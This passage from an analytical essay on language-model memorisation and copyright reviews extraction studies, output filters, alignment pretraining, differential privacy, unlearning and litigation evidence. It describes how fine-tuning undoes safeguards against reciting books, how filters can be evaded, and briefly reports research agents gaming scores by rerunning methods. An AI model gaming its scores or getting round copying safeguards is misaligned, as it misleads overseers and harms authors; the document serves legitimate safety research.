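| | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia, 12 billion | *Harry Potter* | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Llama 3.1 had memorised *Harry Potter* so thoroughly that the researchers generated a near-exact copy of all 304 pages, starting from the first few words of the first chapter. The copy scored 0.992 on a scale where 1 means identical. They call this an extreme case. For most of the 200 books, Llama 3.1's coverage was below 2%, even at the lowest threshold.

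Models memorise some books, such as *Harry Potter*, more than others, such as *Sandman Slim*, and an average hides this variation. Llama 3.1 could reproduce about 0.6% of passages drawn at random from Books3, the pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that the study used, yet it had memorised effectively all of George Orwell's *1984*. An author can therefore learn almost nothing about their own book from the average rate a developer reports.

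Coverage depends as much on the model as on the book. Llama 3.1 covered 49.1% of *The Alchemist*, while models of similar size from DeepSeek and Alibaba covered 3.9% and 5.8%. Newer Llama models typically memorised more than older ones of the same size. Coverage also depends on how much text the model is given. Llama 3.1's coverage of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* rose from about 12.5% with 50 tokens before each passage to nearly 80% with 800. These figures are therefore better read as lower limits, though most of the text of some books could not be extracted however much text the model was given.

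Cooper and colleagues tested only models that continue a text, not models trained to chat. Their results show how much copying chat training has to prevent, but not how well it does so. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reports that some commercial chat products could be made to output long stretches of books despite their safeguards.

### Training on one author and recovering another

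Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, studied how fine-tuning a finished chat model affects copying. They tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.1 on 81 copyrighted books by 47 authors. At test time, they gave the model a description of what happens in a passage, but no extract from the book, and had it write the passage. They repeated this 100 times for every passage.

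Their main measure is book memorisation coverage:

coverage at k = words of the book inside a matching run of at least k words / all words of the book

Suppose a model's answers match a 1,000-word story in three runs, of 30, 20 and 3 words. At k = 5, the first two runs count, so coverage is 5%. At k = 25, only the first counts, so coverage is 3%. The researchers used k = 5 and combined the matches from all the answers. They didn't count runs that were already in the request.

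Before further training, GPT-4o's average coverage was 7.36%, and no answer copied more than 26 words in a row. It answered the requests rather than refusing them, and described the right events in its own words.

The team then fine-tuned the models on the novels of Haruki Murakami and tested them on books by 32 other authors. Here are five of the results for GPT-4o:

| Book | Coverage (before / after) | Longest copied run, in words (before / after) | Runs over 20 words, after |
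|---|---|---|---|
| *Coraline*, Neil Gaiman | 7.9% / 91.9% | 11 / 394 | 249 |
| *The Handmaid's Tale*, Margaret Atwood | 6.3% / 72.3% | 18 / 425 | 551 |
| *Between the World and Me*, Ta-Nehisi Coates | 4.8% / 53.8% | 13 / 354 | 106 |
| *The Client*, John Grisham | 7.7% / 47.2% | 15 / 20 | 0 |
| *Human Acts*, Han Kang | 6.3% / 25.4% | 13 / 15 | 0 |

Murakami did not write any of these books, so the 425 words of Atwood can't have come from the fine-tuning data and must have been in GPT-4o already. When the researchers paired five other training authors with test books at random, coverage was almost the same as with Murakami, with a correlation of 0.98.

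Fine-tuning on Virginia Woolf's novels, which are in the public domain, restored about as much of *The Handmaid's Tale* as fine-tuning on Murakami. Computer-generated stories had much less effect. Liu and colleagues think this is because Woolf's novels were almost certainly in the pretraining data and the generated stories weren't, so training on Woolf restores the model's access to what it learned then. That is plausible, but Woolf's prose also differs from the generated stories in many other ways, and the experiment doesn't rule those out as the cause.

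Each fine-tuning set contained fewer than 6,000 passages. A few thousand examples with no harmful content were therefore enough to undo much of whatever had kept GPT-4o from copying, just as ordinary customer-service conversations made a smaller version of the model worse at judging questions of privacy.

### One model at three stages

OpenAI has not released GPT-4o's base model, so the GPT-4o results can't show how much text the model would have copied before chat training. Meta has released both the base and chat versions of Llama 3.1 405B. Liu and colleagues tested both, then fine-tuned the chat version on Murakami and tested it again.

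| Llama 3.1 405B | Coverage of tested books at k = 5 |
|---|---|
| Base model | up to 92.0% |
| After Meta's instruction tuning | 10.5% to 24.5% |
| After further fine-tuning on Murakami | 49.7% to 80.3% |

The base model reproduced passages of up to 2,680 words. Instruction tuning removed most of this copying from the output, and fine-tuning on text by an unrelated author brought most of it back. The same pattern held for two French novels, although the fine-tuning text was entirely in English.

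Liu and colleagues conclude that alignment hides memorised text without removing it. This is hard to dispute for the text that was recovered, because if instruction tuning had erased those sentences from the weights, training on Murakami's novels could not have restored them. We would also expect this from the formula for the ideal result of RLHF, in which any answer the starting model could give keeps some probability.

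The product formula shows why a very low rate of copying is poor evidence that the text is gone. Suppose a model has memorised a passage of 50 tokens and gives each one a probability of 99%. It will reproduce the passage exactly 61% of the time. If further training lowers each probability to 80%, that falls to 0.0014%, about 42,000 times less often, although the right token is still the most probable one at every step. A second small change in the other direction would bring the passage back. Nobody has shown that this happened inside Llama, where training may have changed a few early tokens a great deal and the rest hardly at all.

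Fine-tuning may have removed some of the memorised text. The fine-tuned model's highest coverage was 80.3%, compared with 92.0% for the base model, and the missing text could be erased or just harder to extract. In Pappu and colleagues' experiments with code, the model could still reproduce some memorised examples after reinforcement learning but not others. A single training run can both suppress memorised text and remove some of it.

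It is also unclear which part of Meta's instruction tuning reduced the copying. That training used far more than a few thousand labels, and much of it probably had nothing to do with copyright. A chat model that has learned to write a fresh answer to every request will copy less even if no label penalised copying. If that happened here, the protection was largely a side effect of the model's style, which would help explain why training on a different style removed it.

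### Chance matches

Cooper (2026), who led the study of open-weight models, argues in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* that the coverage figures are invalid because five words is too short a match. Cooper points out that researchers normally require a match of at least 50 tokens, or about 37 words, before they call it extraction. A phrase such as "two cups on the table" may come from a particular novel or simply from knowing English. The measure also counts every place in the book where a matching phrase occurs, even if only one of thousands of answers contained it.

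The revised version of Liu and colleagues' paper gives two estimates of how much coverage chance alone produces. Coverage averaged 0.9% when the researchers compared one book directly with an unrelated one, and 11.1% when they compared a book with the fine-tuned models' answers about an unrelated book. The second figure is probably higher because a hundred answers per passage contain far more text, and so far more common phrases, than one book does. It is the fairer comparison, and by that measure the low end of the range for the chat version of Llama, 10.5%, is about the level of chance.

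The revised paper also breaks coverage down by run length. For the models trained on Murakami, average coverage was 48.5%, but 76.6% of the covered words were only in runs of five to nine words. Only 5.6% were in runs of 50 words or more, or roughly 3% of the text of these books. The average therefore greatly overstates how much of a typical book the models demonstrably memorised. A few books are exceptions. In GPT-4o's answers, runs of at least 50 words covered 68.9% of *Coraline* and 43.6% of both *The Hunger Games* and *Twilight*.

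Cooper also objects that the requests may reveal some of the words. A description of a passage names its characters and events in order, and removing exact five-word overlaps doesn't fully correct for this. In Cooper's invented example, a description mentions Frodo, his companion Sam and a walk down to the marsh, and the model writes "Frodo and Sam went down to the marsh". That matches eight words of the imaginary book without any memorisation. The 11.1% estimate doesn't account for this problem, because those answers followed descriptions of a different book.

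Liu and colleagues found almost no correlation between how closely a description resembled the original and how much the model copied. But they measured copying by the longest match for each passage, which is a poor measure of matches of five or six words. Training on the generated stories is a more useful comparison because it gave the model practice at the same task. It raised GPT-4o's coverage of *The Handmaid's Tale* from 6.3% to 19.4%, while the longest copied run stayed at 18 words. Much of that increase may come from skill at the task, and 19.4% is also far below the 72.3% reached after training on Murakami.

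Cooper would settle the matter by running the whole procedure on books published after the models were trained, as the study of open-weight models did. Without that control, a coverage figure of 25% or 45% means little. In 24 of the 243 combinations of book and model, coverage was between 20% and 51% even though no copied run was longer than 20 words. One of these was GPT-4o on *The Client*, with 47.2% coverage.

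This weakens the 49.7% figure at the lower end of the recovered range for Llama, but not the conclusion that copied text survived chat training. A run of 425 consecutive words of Atwood could not come from chance or from rearranging a description, and Cooper accepts the long runs as genuine extraction. Cooper also describes independent evidence from a later version of Nasr and colleagues' study, in which they fine-tuned ChatGPT through OpenAI's public service and recovered pieces of *New York Times* articles, counting only matches of at least 50 tokens.

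### Popular books

Many of the 81 test books are bestsellers or prizewinners, and the popular ones were extracted most completely. The rank correlation between coverage and the number of Goodreads ratings was 0.70. Cooper and colleagues likewise found the heaviest memorisation mostly in well-known books. A typical novel is probably at much less risk than *Twilight* because it is too obscure for the model to have memorised much of it, and not because of the labels.

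Popularity also makes a copied passage harder to trace to its source. A famous novel may be in the training data as a complete file and also in pieces, on fan sites and in collections of quotations. To see which source mattered, Liu and colleagues searched two public collections of web text for the 50 longest copied passages from each book. On average, 61% of the passages were missing, but this fell to 26% when the search ignored capital letters and punctuation. With that looser search, about 13% of the passages longer than 150 words were still missing.

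Eighty of the 81 books are in at least one of two well-known pirated collections. Together with the missing runs, this is decent circumstantial evidence that the models learned from complete copies, although the public collections don't contain everything on the web. If the models also learned from excerpts on the web, the developer would have to find and delete those as well as the pirated file, then train again, to remove the whole book.

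### A hundred tries, and a model most people can't retrain

Coverage combines 100 answers per passage, but a user normally asks once. If a model copies a sentence in 1% of its answers, there is a 63% chance that the sentence appears at least once in 100 answers, and coverage then counts it as fully as one the model copies every time. Coverage is therefore useful for finding out what the weights contain, but it is a poor estimate of what a user will see.

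Repetition can't explain the difference between the stages, however, because GPT-4o got the same number of tries before its fine-tuning. Cooper estimates that 81 books produce about two million answers per model. If so, GPT-4o wrote about two million passages before fine-tuning without copying more than 26 words in a row. That is an excellent record for one way of prompting, even though answers about the same passage aren't independent tests, but a modest change to the weights ended it. On the working definition of accountability, the copying rate was low and well measured, but it did not hold when conditions changed.

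How much that matters depends on who can change the conditions. Someone chatting with GPT-4o has no access to its weights. Cooper adds that the procedure cost an estimated $11,500 for GPT-4o alone and yields scattered fragments that nobody could put in order without owning the book. That makes it impractical for piracy, and Cooper and colleagues make the same point about their own technique, which needs about half the book as input.

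Besides enabling piracy, fine-tuning can cause unintended copying. OpenAI and Google sell fine-tuning to business customers, and anyone can retrain a model whose weights are public. A company might train a writing assistant on novels and end up with a product that copies published books. Users could get copied passages without asking for them, so a novelist could unknowingly publish someone else's paragraph. In GPT-4o's answers, 39.9% of the copied runs longer than 20 words came from a different part of the book than the one described. One passage from Salman Rushdie's *Midnight's Children* appeared in response to 23 different descriptions.

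To catch this, the company would have to test its own fine-tuned model for copying.

### What output filters add

Google runs a check outside the model. When Gemini's answer matched a protected book too closely, Liu and colleagues often received an empty reply that listed recitation as the reason for stopping, along with the book's title and the position of the match. They saw this for *Twilight*, *The Hunger Games*, *Sapiens* and several other books, after fine-tuning had already weakened the model's own tendency to avoid reproducing protected text.

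Such a filter does not depend on the model's weights, so retraining the model doesn't switch it off. It also makes failures easier to trace and correct than labels do, because a blocked reply identifies the book and the company can add a missing title to its list without training anything. A program can check every answer against a standard such as "no more than 40 consecutive words from any listed book".

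Gemini's filter still let through a lot of copied text. For *The Hunger Games*, Gemini's longest copied run was 76 words, compared with 467 for GPT-4o, but it produced 462 runs of more than 20 words. For *Sapiens*, it copied 445 words in a row and reached 85.1% coverage, the highest of the three models for that book, even though the filter blocked some of its answers. Calculating the filter's error rate would also require the number of answers it blocked. The filter may not account for the whole difference between Gemini and GPT-4o, since the models may have memorised different amounts.

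Small changes to the text, even to capitals and punctuation, can also get past a filter that looks for exact matches. Ignoring these differences in the web search more than halved the share of passages that seemed to be missing. A looser filter would catch more copies but also block more legitimate quotations, including the Bible verses that nearly every model can reproduce.

Filters protect only the products that run them. Google can filter what passes between Gemini and its customers, but anyone who downloads Llama's weights can run the model without a filter. The only protection that comes with an open model's weights is what the model learned in training, and the three-stage comparison shows that a small amount of further training can weaken that protection.

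A filter also needs something to compare the answer with. Liu and colleagues infer that Google keeps copies of the books in the system that serves Gemini, though it might instead store fingerprints computed from the text. Either is practical for published books, which have titles and known owners. A filter for private phone numbers would need a list of those numbers, which developers usually lack.

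## Experiments that put the control into pretraining

Using labels to teach a model to refuse doesn't remove a private phone number from its weights, and an output filter can't block a number that nobody has put on its blocklist. The superficial alignment hypothesis holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge during pretraining, which suggests that developers should try to control that knowledge then. Some teams have changed the pretraining text to shape how a model behaves, and others have tried to stop the model from storing certain text.

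### Scoring the pretraining text

*Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) describes an early attempt to build control into pretraining, using small models with 124 million weights. Automatic classifiers scored every sentence of the training text for toxicity or for personal details. In the method that worked best overall, the researchers put a "good" or "bad" marker before each sentence according to its score, then trained the model on all the text by ordinary next-token prediction. To use the model, they started its output with the "good" marker. The model still learned what offensive text looks like, but the marker steered it away from producing such text.

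This cut the average toxicity score from 0.0141 to 0.0011, about 13-fold. The researchers also tried starting with ordinary pretraining and adding the markers later. A model trained with markers throughout produced about 1.3 personal details per thousand characters, compared with 1.8 when markers were used for only the second half of training and 2.3 when they were used for only the last tenth. When another language model searched for prompts that would draw out personal details, the model trained with markers throughout took ten rounds of attack to get as bad as a fine-tuned model was after one, but its score was still getting worse at that point.

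The comparison doesn't separate the effect of earlier feedback from the effect of more feedback, because the model with markers throughout training had about ten times as many scored tokens as the one that got them only in the last tenth. The detector for personal details also counted the names of people, places and organisations, whether real or invented, so a lower score doesn't show that the model had memorised less.

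### Documents about well-behaved AI

Much of the internet's writing about AI describes machines that deceive people or seize power. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether such text makes an assistant behave worse. They trained four versions of a model with 6.9 billion weights on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of longer, better-quality documents, a stage known as midtraining. They trained one version on ordinary text and another on text with most discussion of AI filtered out. For the other two, they added invented articles, stories and lectures, about 1% of the total, in which an AI chose the good course of action for one version and the bad course for the other.

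The test had 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and offering an AI assistant two actions. Of these, 2,671 came from articles about AI safety, and the invented documents covered similar situations. The other 1,503 came from textbooks and had no matching documents.

| Pretraining text | Bad action chosen, article questions | Bad action chosen, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
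| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

All four models then received the same post-training on 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 preference pairs. When the prompt also asked for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the ordinary model still chose the bad action on 34% of the article questions, while the one pretrained on good examples chose it on 9%. So the effect of pretraining lasted through post-training on far more than a few thousand labels. But the comparison is somewhat unfair to post-training, because the safety examples used there dealt mainly with toxic or dangerous requests, while the test was about deception and power-seeking. The model pretrained on bad examples also ended up better than the ordinary one, which is hard to explain if a model simply copies the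 AI characters in its training text.

Tice and colleagues call the loss of general ability minimal, averaging two to four percentage points across seven tests. But scores fell from 66% to 55% on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning where guessing scores 50%. Each version had only one full training run, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

Korbak is also the first author of a less encouraging follow-up from March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* His team started with a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini. They trained one copy on 340 million tokens of the good documents from the earlier study, trained another on the same amount of the bad documents, and left a third without this training. They then gave all three copies supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and reasoning questions, with no safety training.

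On the original two-choice questions, the models ranked in the expected order, with smaller gaps. On tests built from more realistic conversations, the model trained on good documents and the one trained on bad documents mostly scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the third copy. On one test of concern for human well-being, the model trained on bad documents scored better than the one trained on good documents. When the models had to carry out tasks, such as coding problems that they could pass only by cheating, their average scores didn't differ significantly.

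The two studies don't contradict each other on the questions they share. Together they suggest that the documents teach a model how to answer that kind of question, and that much less carries over to its other behavior. OpenAI acknowledges that 340 million tokens may have been too few, or that documents added earlier in pretraining might have a more lasting effect. Neither study measured leakage of training text or copying from books.

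### Where pretraining now ends

Tice's team also tried adding the good documents only in the last 1% of base-model training, using about a tenth as many. After post-training, that model chose the bad action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the model trained on them throughout. Most of the benefit therefore didn't depend on starting early, so a developer could add such documents to an existing base model.

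That is hard to classify as either pretraining or post-training. The midtraining text in the same study included a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions with answers, to familiarize the base models with the test's format. A base model of this kind has been trained on question answering before anyone fine-tunes it. If a thousand examples, or three in a prompt, then turn it into a good assistant, the result can't be attributed to unlabelled text alone. This weakens the superficial alignment hypothesis as a claim about newer base models, although it matters less for GPT-3 or the first LLaMA.

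### Differential privacy

Training can also limit how much a model learns from any one piece of text. The usual method is differential privacy, which compares two datasets, D and D′, that differ in one unit, such as one document. *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) gives the definition, which in its standard form requires that for any two such datasets and any set S of possible results,

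Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ exp(ε) · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Here M is the randomized training procedure, which outputs a trained model. S could be the set of models that give a certain phone number when asked for it. Under the inequality, the chance of getting such a model with the unit included is at most exp(ε) times the chance without it, plus a small allowance δ. Smaller values of ε and δ mean stronger privacy.

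*VaultGemma* (2025) reports a guarantee of ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for Google's billion-weight model of the same name. Suppose a model trained without a particular passage would have a one-in-a-million chance of giving someone's number. Since exp(2) is about 7.4, adding the passage can raise that chance to at most about 7.4 in a million.

Google changed each training step to get this guarantee. For every sequence of text in a batch, the program calculates how that sequence alone would adjust the weights and shrinks the adjustment if it exceeds a fixed size. It then combines the adjustments and adds random noise. Larger batches reduce the relative effect of the noise, so each VaultGemma batch contained about 518,000 sequences.

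Unlike a learned refusal, this protection survives retraining. *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning* notes that no further calculation on the result can weaken the guarantee unless it uses the protected data again. If someone fine-tuned VaultGemma on Murakami's novels, as Liu's team did with GPT-4o, the limit for each pretraining sequence would still hold. This is the only method here with a rate that a developer can state in advance and that holds whatever anyone later does to the weights.

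However, the guarantee covers only the chosen unit, which for VaultGemma is a sequence of 1,024 tokens. One person's details may appear in many sequences, and a novel fills more than a hundred. Sinha and McKenna (2025) explain in their post *VaultGemma* that the model essentially doesn't learn a fact that appears in only one sequence, but can generally supply one that appears in many. They say protection for each user would be better where developers can tell whose data is whose. Google Research's *Fine-tuning LLMs with user-level differential privacy* describes how to do this by limiting how many examples each user contributes and, in one version, adding more noise. This is hard to apply to web pages, where a stranger may have posted someone's phone number.

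### Repeated text

Google included some documents in VaultGemma's training data up to seven times because it wanted more text from its better sources. The guarantee applies to each copy separately. For seven copies together, the factor grows from exp(2) to exp(14), or about 1.2 million, so a one-in-a-million chance could become a certainty without violating the guarantee.

A complementary method is deduplication, in which a program searches the data before training for identical or nearly identical passages and keeps one copy of each. Carlini's team found that memorisation grows with the number of copies, and VaultGemma offers some indirect evidence that repetition still matters when training is private. Google tested VaultGemma on about a million passages, sampled evenly across its training sources, by giving it 50 tokens and checking whether it produced the next 50. Google found no memorisation,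 although every earlier Gemma model had some.

*Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, a 2026 workshop paper by Diwan, Wang and Alabi, reports a similar test on 14,460 passages that appear at least five times in the Pile, a public collection of text. VaultGemma completed 7.6% of them exactly. Gemma 2, which has twice as many weights and was trained without differential privacy, completed 10.9%. These results don't contradict Google's guarantee, which never covered repeated text, but they show how much a clean result depends on which passages the tester chooses. The copy counts come from the Pile, not Google's own data, so they only approximate how often the model was trained on each passage.

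Deduplication is less effective when copies differ, as quotations from a popular novel often do. Removing copies also conflicts with developers' practice of repeating good sources on purpose, and models learn true facts partly through repetition.

### What privacy costs in facts

*The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, 2026) measured how this kind of training affects factual error. The researchers gave models the titles of Wikipedia articles, had them write the articles, and automatically checked each claim against the originals. The table combines their results with benchmark scores from Google's report. TriviaQA tests general knowledge and ARC-Easy tests school science.

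| Test | VaultGemma, 1 billion weights | Gemma 3, 1 billion | Gemma 2, 2 billion | GPT-2, 1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, correct answers | 11.2% | 39.8% | not given | 6.0% |
| ARC-Easy, correct answers | 51.8% | 71.3% | not given | 51.1% |
| Articles on AI, correct claims | 43.2% | 51.9% | 49.4% | 27.7% |
| Articles on science, correct claims | 39.5% | 50.4% | 50.3% | 39.1% |
| Random older articles, correct claims | 22.0% | 26.6% | 28.7% | 17.6% |

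VaultGemma's score on general knowledge is 72% lower than Gemma 3's. On science it did no better than GPT-2, which dates from 2019. No comparison isolates the effect of privacy exactly, because Gemma 3 had different training data and Gemma 2, which shared VaultGemma's, is twice as large. But VaultGemma scored lower in every comparison with a model newer than GPT-2.

Ramesh and colleagues found that when the private models hadn't learned a rare fact, they wrote something false instead of leaving it out. The noise flattened their next-token probabilities, so more of the probability went to wrong continuations. On Kalai's theory, departing from the probabilities of the training text can reduce errors, but random noise doesn't push a model in a direction that reduces them.

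Adding privacy reduced accuracy less in fine-tuning than in pretraining, but fine-tuning also improved accuracy less. GPT-J, an older model, got 32.9% of claims right before fine-tuning and 37.7% after ordinary fine-tuning on new articles about AI. With privacy, it got 33.8% at ε = 16 and 31.6% at ε = 8, slightly below its score before fine-tuning. A hospital that fine-tuned a model on patient letters this way might protect the patients but teach the model very little.

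In a separate experiment with GPT-2 and invented facts, the model failed to learn a fact even after 900 repetitions whenever ε was 13 or less. That can't be a general threshold, since VaultGemma clearly learned many facts at ε = 2, presumably in part because its training batches were huge. But reducing leakage this way increases factual error, and labels would have to correct the added errors.

### Openly licensed text

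To address copyright, a developer can limit training to works whose owners have given permission or whose copyright has expired. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) presents eight terabytes of such text from 30 sources and reports that models trained on it can perform well. Under its definition, an open licence must let anyone use, change and share the text for any purpose.

A model can't reproduce an unlicensed novel it never trained on, except for pieces that appear in other sources, as Cooper's test of Phi 4 suggested. Fine-tuning can't recover the rest. An open licence also gives the developer a record of where each text came from, although the uploader may not have had the right to license it.

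The supply of openly licensed text is a bigger difficulty, especially outside English. *The German Commons* (Gienapp, 2025) describes the largest openly licensed German collection at the time, with 154.56 billion tokens from 41 sources, or about 1% of the number of tokens Llama 3 trained on. Many of the cultural works in another collection, *Common Corpus* (2025), date from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, which makes them more useful for historical questions than for medical ones.

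A text that we have permission to copy can still be false or contain somebody's address. Copyright can also remain a problem. Some of the German texts carry a licence that requires credit to the author, which a model normally doesn't give when it reproduces a paragraph.

### Unlearning

If unwanted text is already in a model, a developer can try to remove it by unlearning, which means adjusting the weights so that the model behaves as though it had never trained on that text. One approach turns the usual training around. For each token of the unwanted text, it raises

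log(1 − p(token | preceding text))

which lowers the token's probability, while ordinary training on other text preserves the model's abilities. Korbak and colleagues tried this formula on low-scoring sentences during pretraining. It reduced toxic output a great deal but personal details only slightly, and on personal details it was the least robust of their methods under attack.

A model can also become less likely to produce a passage without losing what it learned from it, so further training could bring the passage back. To test whether removal lasts, a developer would need a second model that never trained on the passage, and would then train both models on unrelated material. If only the first model then recites the passage, it had still retained the text. Liu's team ran much the same test, without the second model, on Llama after Meta's instruction tuning. That tuning was not meant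 as unlearning, but it had suppressed some text, and most of that text came back.

Neither experiment tests a purpose-built unlearning method on a large current model, so they can't show that lasting removal is impossible, but they set a demanding standard for anyone who claims it. Retraining without the text meets that standard for the text itself, but it requires a new training run, and in Borkar's small models even retraining exposed other people's addresses.

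### Repairing behaviour afterwards

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), a study from a fellowship programme at Anthropic, provides the best recent evidence for leaving pretraining alone. AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to correct ten faults in small open models, one at a time. They proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on one processor, received a score and tried again, for up to 48 hours. They could not copy answers from a stronger model.

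The score for each test was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

share = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

Each fault had three to five tests, and the researchers combined the shares with a geometric mean, which is lower when results are uneven. Shares of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1 have a geometric mean of 0.4, compared with an ordinary average of 0.57. Anthropic reports that the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the fault. For all ten faults, the leading method also improved results on a test the agents had never been told about, and the methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an earlier agent that used fine-tuning to reduce flattery and political bias.

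The ten faults included making claims that a supplied text doesn't support, hiding uncertainty and misusing private information. The privacy tests, including PrivacyLens, measured whether the model would share or act on information when it shouldn't. The ten faults did not include reciting memorised text or copying a book. The study therefore supports later repair mostly for the kinds of fault that labels had already handled well, because the prompt contains much of what the model needs.

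The repairs for all ten faults also lowered scores for following precise instructions. The drop was 9.5 to 12 points for five of the faults, including privacy and unsupported claims. The researchers rejected any method that clearly damaged general ability, but their tests were so small that a drop of about 11 points could pass.

In a more ambitious trial, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to correct all ten faults together in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Its best training set from 60 hours and more than 50 attempts had about 2,400 examples, built from simple templates and public datasets. The resulting model scored 65% on an automated audit, while the released Opus 4.8, with Anthropic's full training, scored 72%. This strongly supports the idea that a few thousand examples can change a large commercial model's behaviour, and people had to write few of those examples.

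This is weaker support for accountability. The early version had already had some supervised training on relevant data, so the 2,400 examples don't account for all of the improvement. The agent also chose its best attempt using the same audit that supplied the final score, and Chen, Wen and Kirchner did not test whether the improvement would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. In the main experiments, they caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. The agents mostly cheated by rerunning the same method to get a higher score by chance.

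A model can also have serious faults despite a good audit score. In a later assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic reported that its pre-release audits had not warned it of misalignment as severe as those incidents showed. It has since added tests for the behaviours involved.

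## Records of deployed systems, and how courts have weighed them

Companies rarely publish what their chat models tell customers, so most of the evidence on copying comes from experiments. Copyright lawsuits against OpenAI have also produced evidence from real conversations. Sidney Stein, a federal judge in Manhattan, is hearing about a dozen of these cases together, according to *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026). The plaintiffs are authors and news publishers, including the *New York Times*. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, who supervises the exchange of evidence, ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations, and experts on both sides searched them for copied text.

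### Copying in 20 million conversations

OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), filed on 4 September in the publishers' cases, reports that the company's expert found 24 verbatim copies of the publishers' articles, or 1.2 per million conversations. A second memorandum with the same title, which OpenAI filed in the authors' cases, reports 14 copies from 212 books in the same sample. Both also give counts by the plaintiffs' experts.

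| Works searched for | Whose expert counted | Copies per million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Articles from all the news plaintiffs | OpenAI's | 1.2 |
| *New York Times* and Daily News group | The publishers' | 1.1 |
| Ziff Davis sites | The publisher's | 0.2 |
| Center for Investigative Reporting | The publisher's | 0.08 |
| The Intercept | The publisher's | 0.02 |
| Books | OpenAI's | 0.7 |
| Books | The authors' | 0.3 |

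All of these figures became public through OpenAI's filings, and no court has tested them. Some also come from larger sets of conversations. The authors' side searched 108 million, and The Intercept's rate would be less than half a copy per 20 million conversations. PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026) reports that OpenAI repeated the figure of 24 in a brief on 23 October.

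The copied passages were mostly short. The longest that OpenAI lists from news articles had 29 and 43 words. Twelve of the 14 book passages had 32 words or fewer, and the other two had 67 and 122. Most would therefore fall below the usual 50-token minimum for extraction. So the count isn't low because the experts ignored everything except long passages. (OpenAI adds that no passage exceeded 0.017% of a book. For the passage of 122 words that would take a book of more than 700,000 words, so the percentage looks like a slip.)

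A rate of 1.2 per million is very low for any one user, but it would still mean about 12,000 copied passages in 10 billion conversations. The experts also searched only for the plaintiffs' works, so the rate excludes passages copied from other works, such as song lyrics and novels by authors who haven't sued.

A search for verbatim text also misses summaries and outlines, which are the authors' main objection to ChatGPT's answers. In October 2025 Stein refused to dismiss their claim over these. Syracuse Law Review's *OpenAI Gets Denied Dismissal in Copyright Infringement Claim* explains that he thought a reasonable jury could find some answers substantially similar to the books, and that his examples included two answers based on George R. R. Martin's work. According to Loeb & Loeb's *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025), he considered answers that the authors had submitted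 after filing their complaint. He has not found that any of the answers infringes. The legal position is different for news, because Stein has also held that works sharing only facts and ideas are not substantially similar.

An earlier estimate shows how much the choice of measure matters. OpenAI (2025) wrote in a letter to the court that the publishers' expert expected 0.001% to 0.006% of the sampled conversations to contain relevant information. In a sample of 20 million, that would be 200 to 1,200 conversations, or eight to fifty times the number of verbatim copies.

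### How the sample was drawn

The publishers first asked for 120 million conversations from December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI offered 20 million, and the publishers accepted (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit*). In October 2025, the company proposed to search the sample itself and hand over only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' works. Wang refused, and Stein upheld her order in January 2026. Wang reasoned that conversations without any copied text also bear on whether ChatGPT competes with the plaintiffs. Those conversations are also needed to calculate what share of the sample contains copied text.

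The publishers say the sample is unreliable. In a July 2026 motion for sanctions, the News Plaintiffs (2026) allege that OpenAI deleted or compressed billions of conversations after the *Times* sued. They also allege that it replaced about 10% of the conversations chosen for the sample, partly because it had deleted them and partly because of a processing error, and that these replacements left the sample with too few conversations in which ChatGPT had searched the web. OpenAI's first version of the sample had 19 billion redactions, and Wang called it unusable. OpenAI supplied a less redacted version in January 2026.

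Mealey's *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs' Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026) reports that OpenAI responded in August that the publishers were mischaracterising events and attacking routine practice. The dispute was still open when both sides asked Stein for judgment in September. PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* explains that the publishers therefore asked him to rule on copied output against OpenAI's partner, Microsoft, but not yet against OpenAI.

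The replacements alone probably didn't change the result much. If the missing tenth had contained copying at ten times the rate of the rest, the expert would have found about 46 copies (2.3 per million) instead of 24. The deletions are a more serious gap. They included conversations that users had deleted themselves or held in a temporary mode, and people who use ChatGPT to get around a paywall may be more likely to do either, although nobody has shown this.

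The sample also covers only the consumer version of ChatGPT. The publishers say that OpenAI destroyed nearly all logs from its API, the service other companies use to build products on its models. And the count is evidence about a past product, since the newest models at issue in the case are GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini.

### Rare requests and memorised text

The experts counted what reached users, which depends on the users as well as on the model. Roughly,

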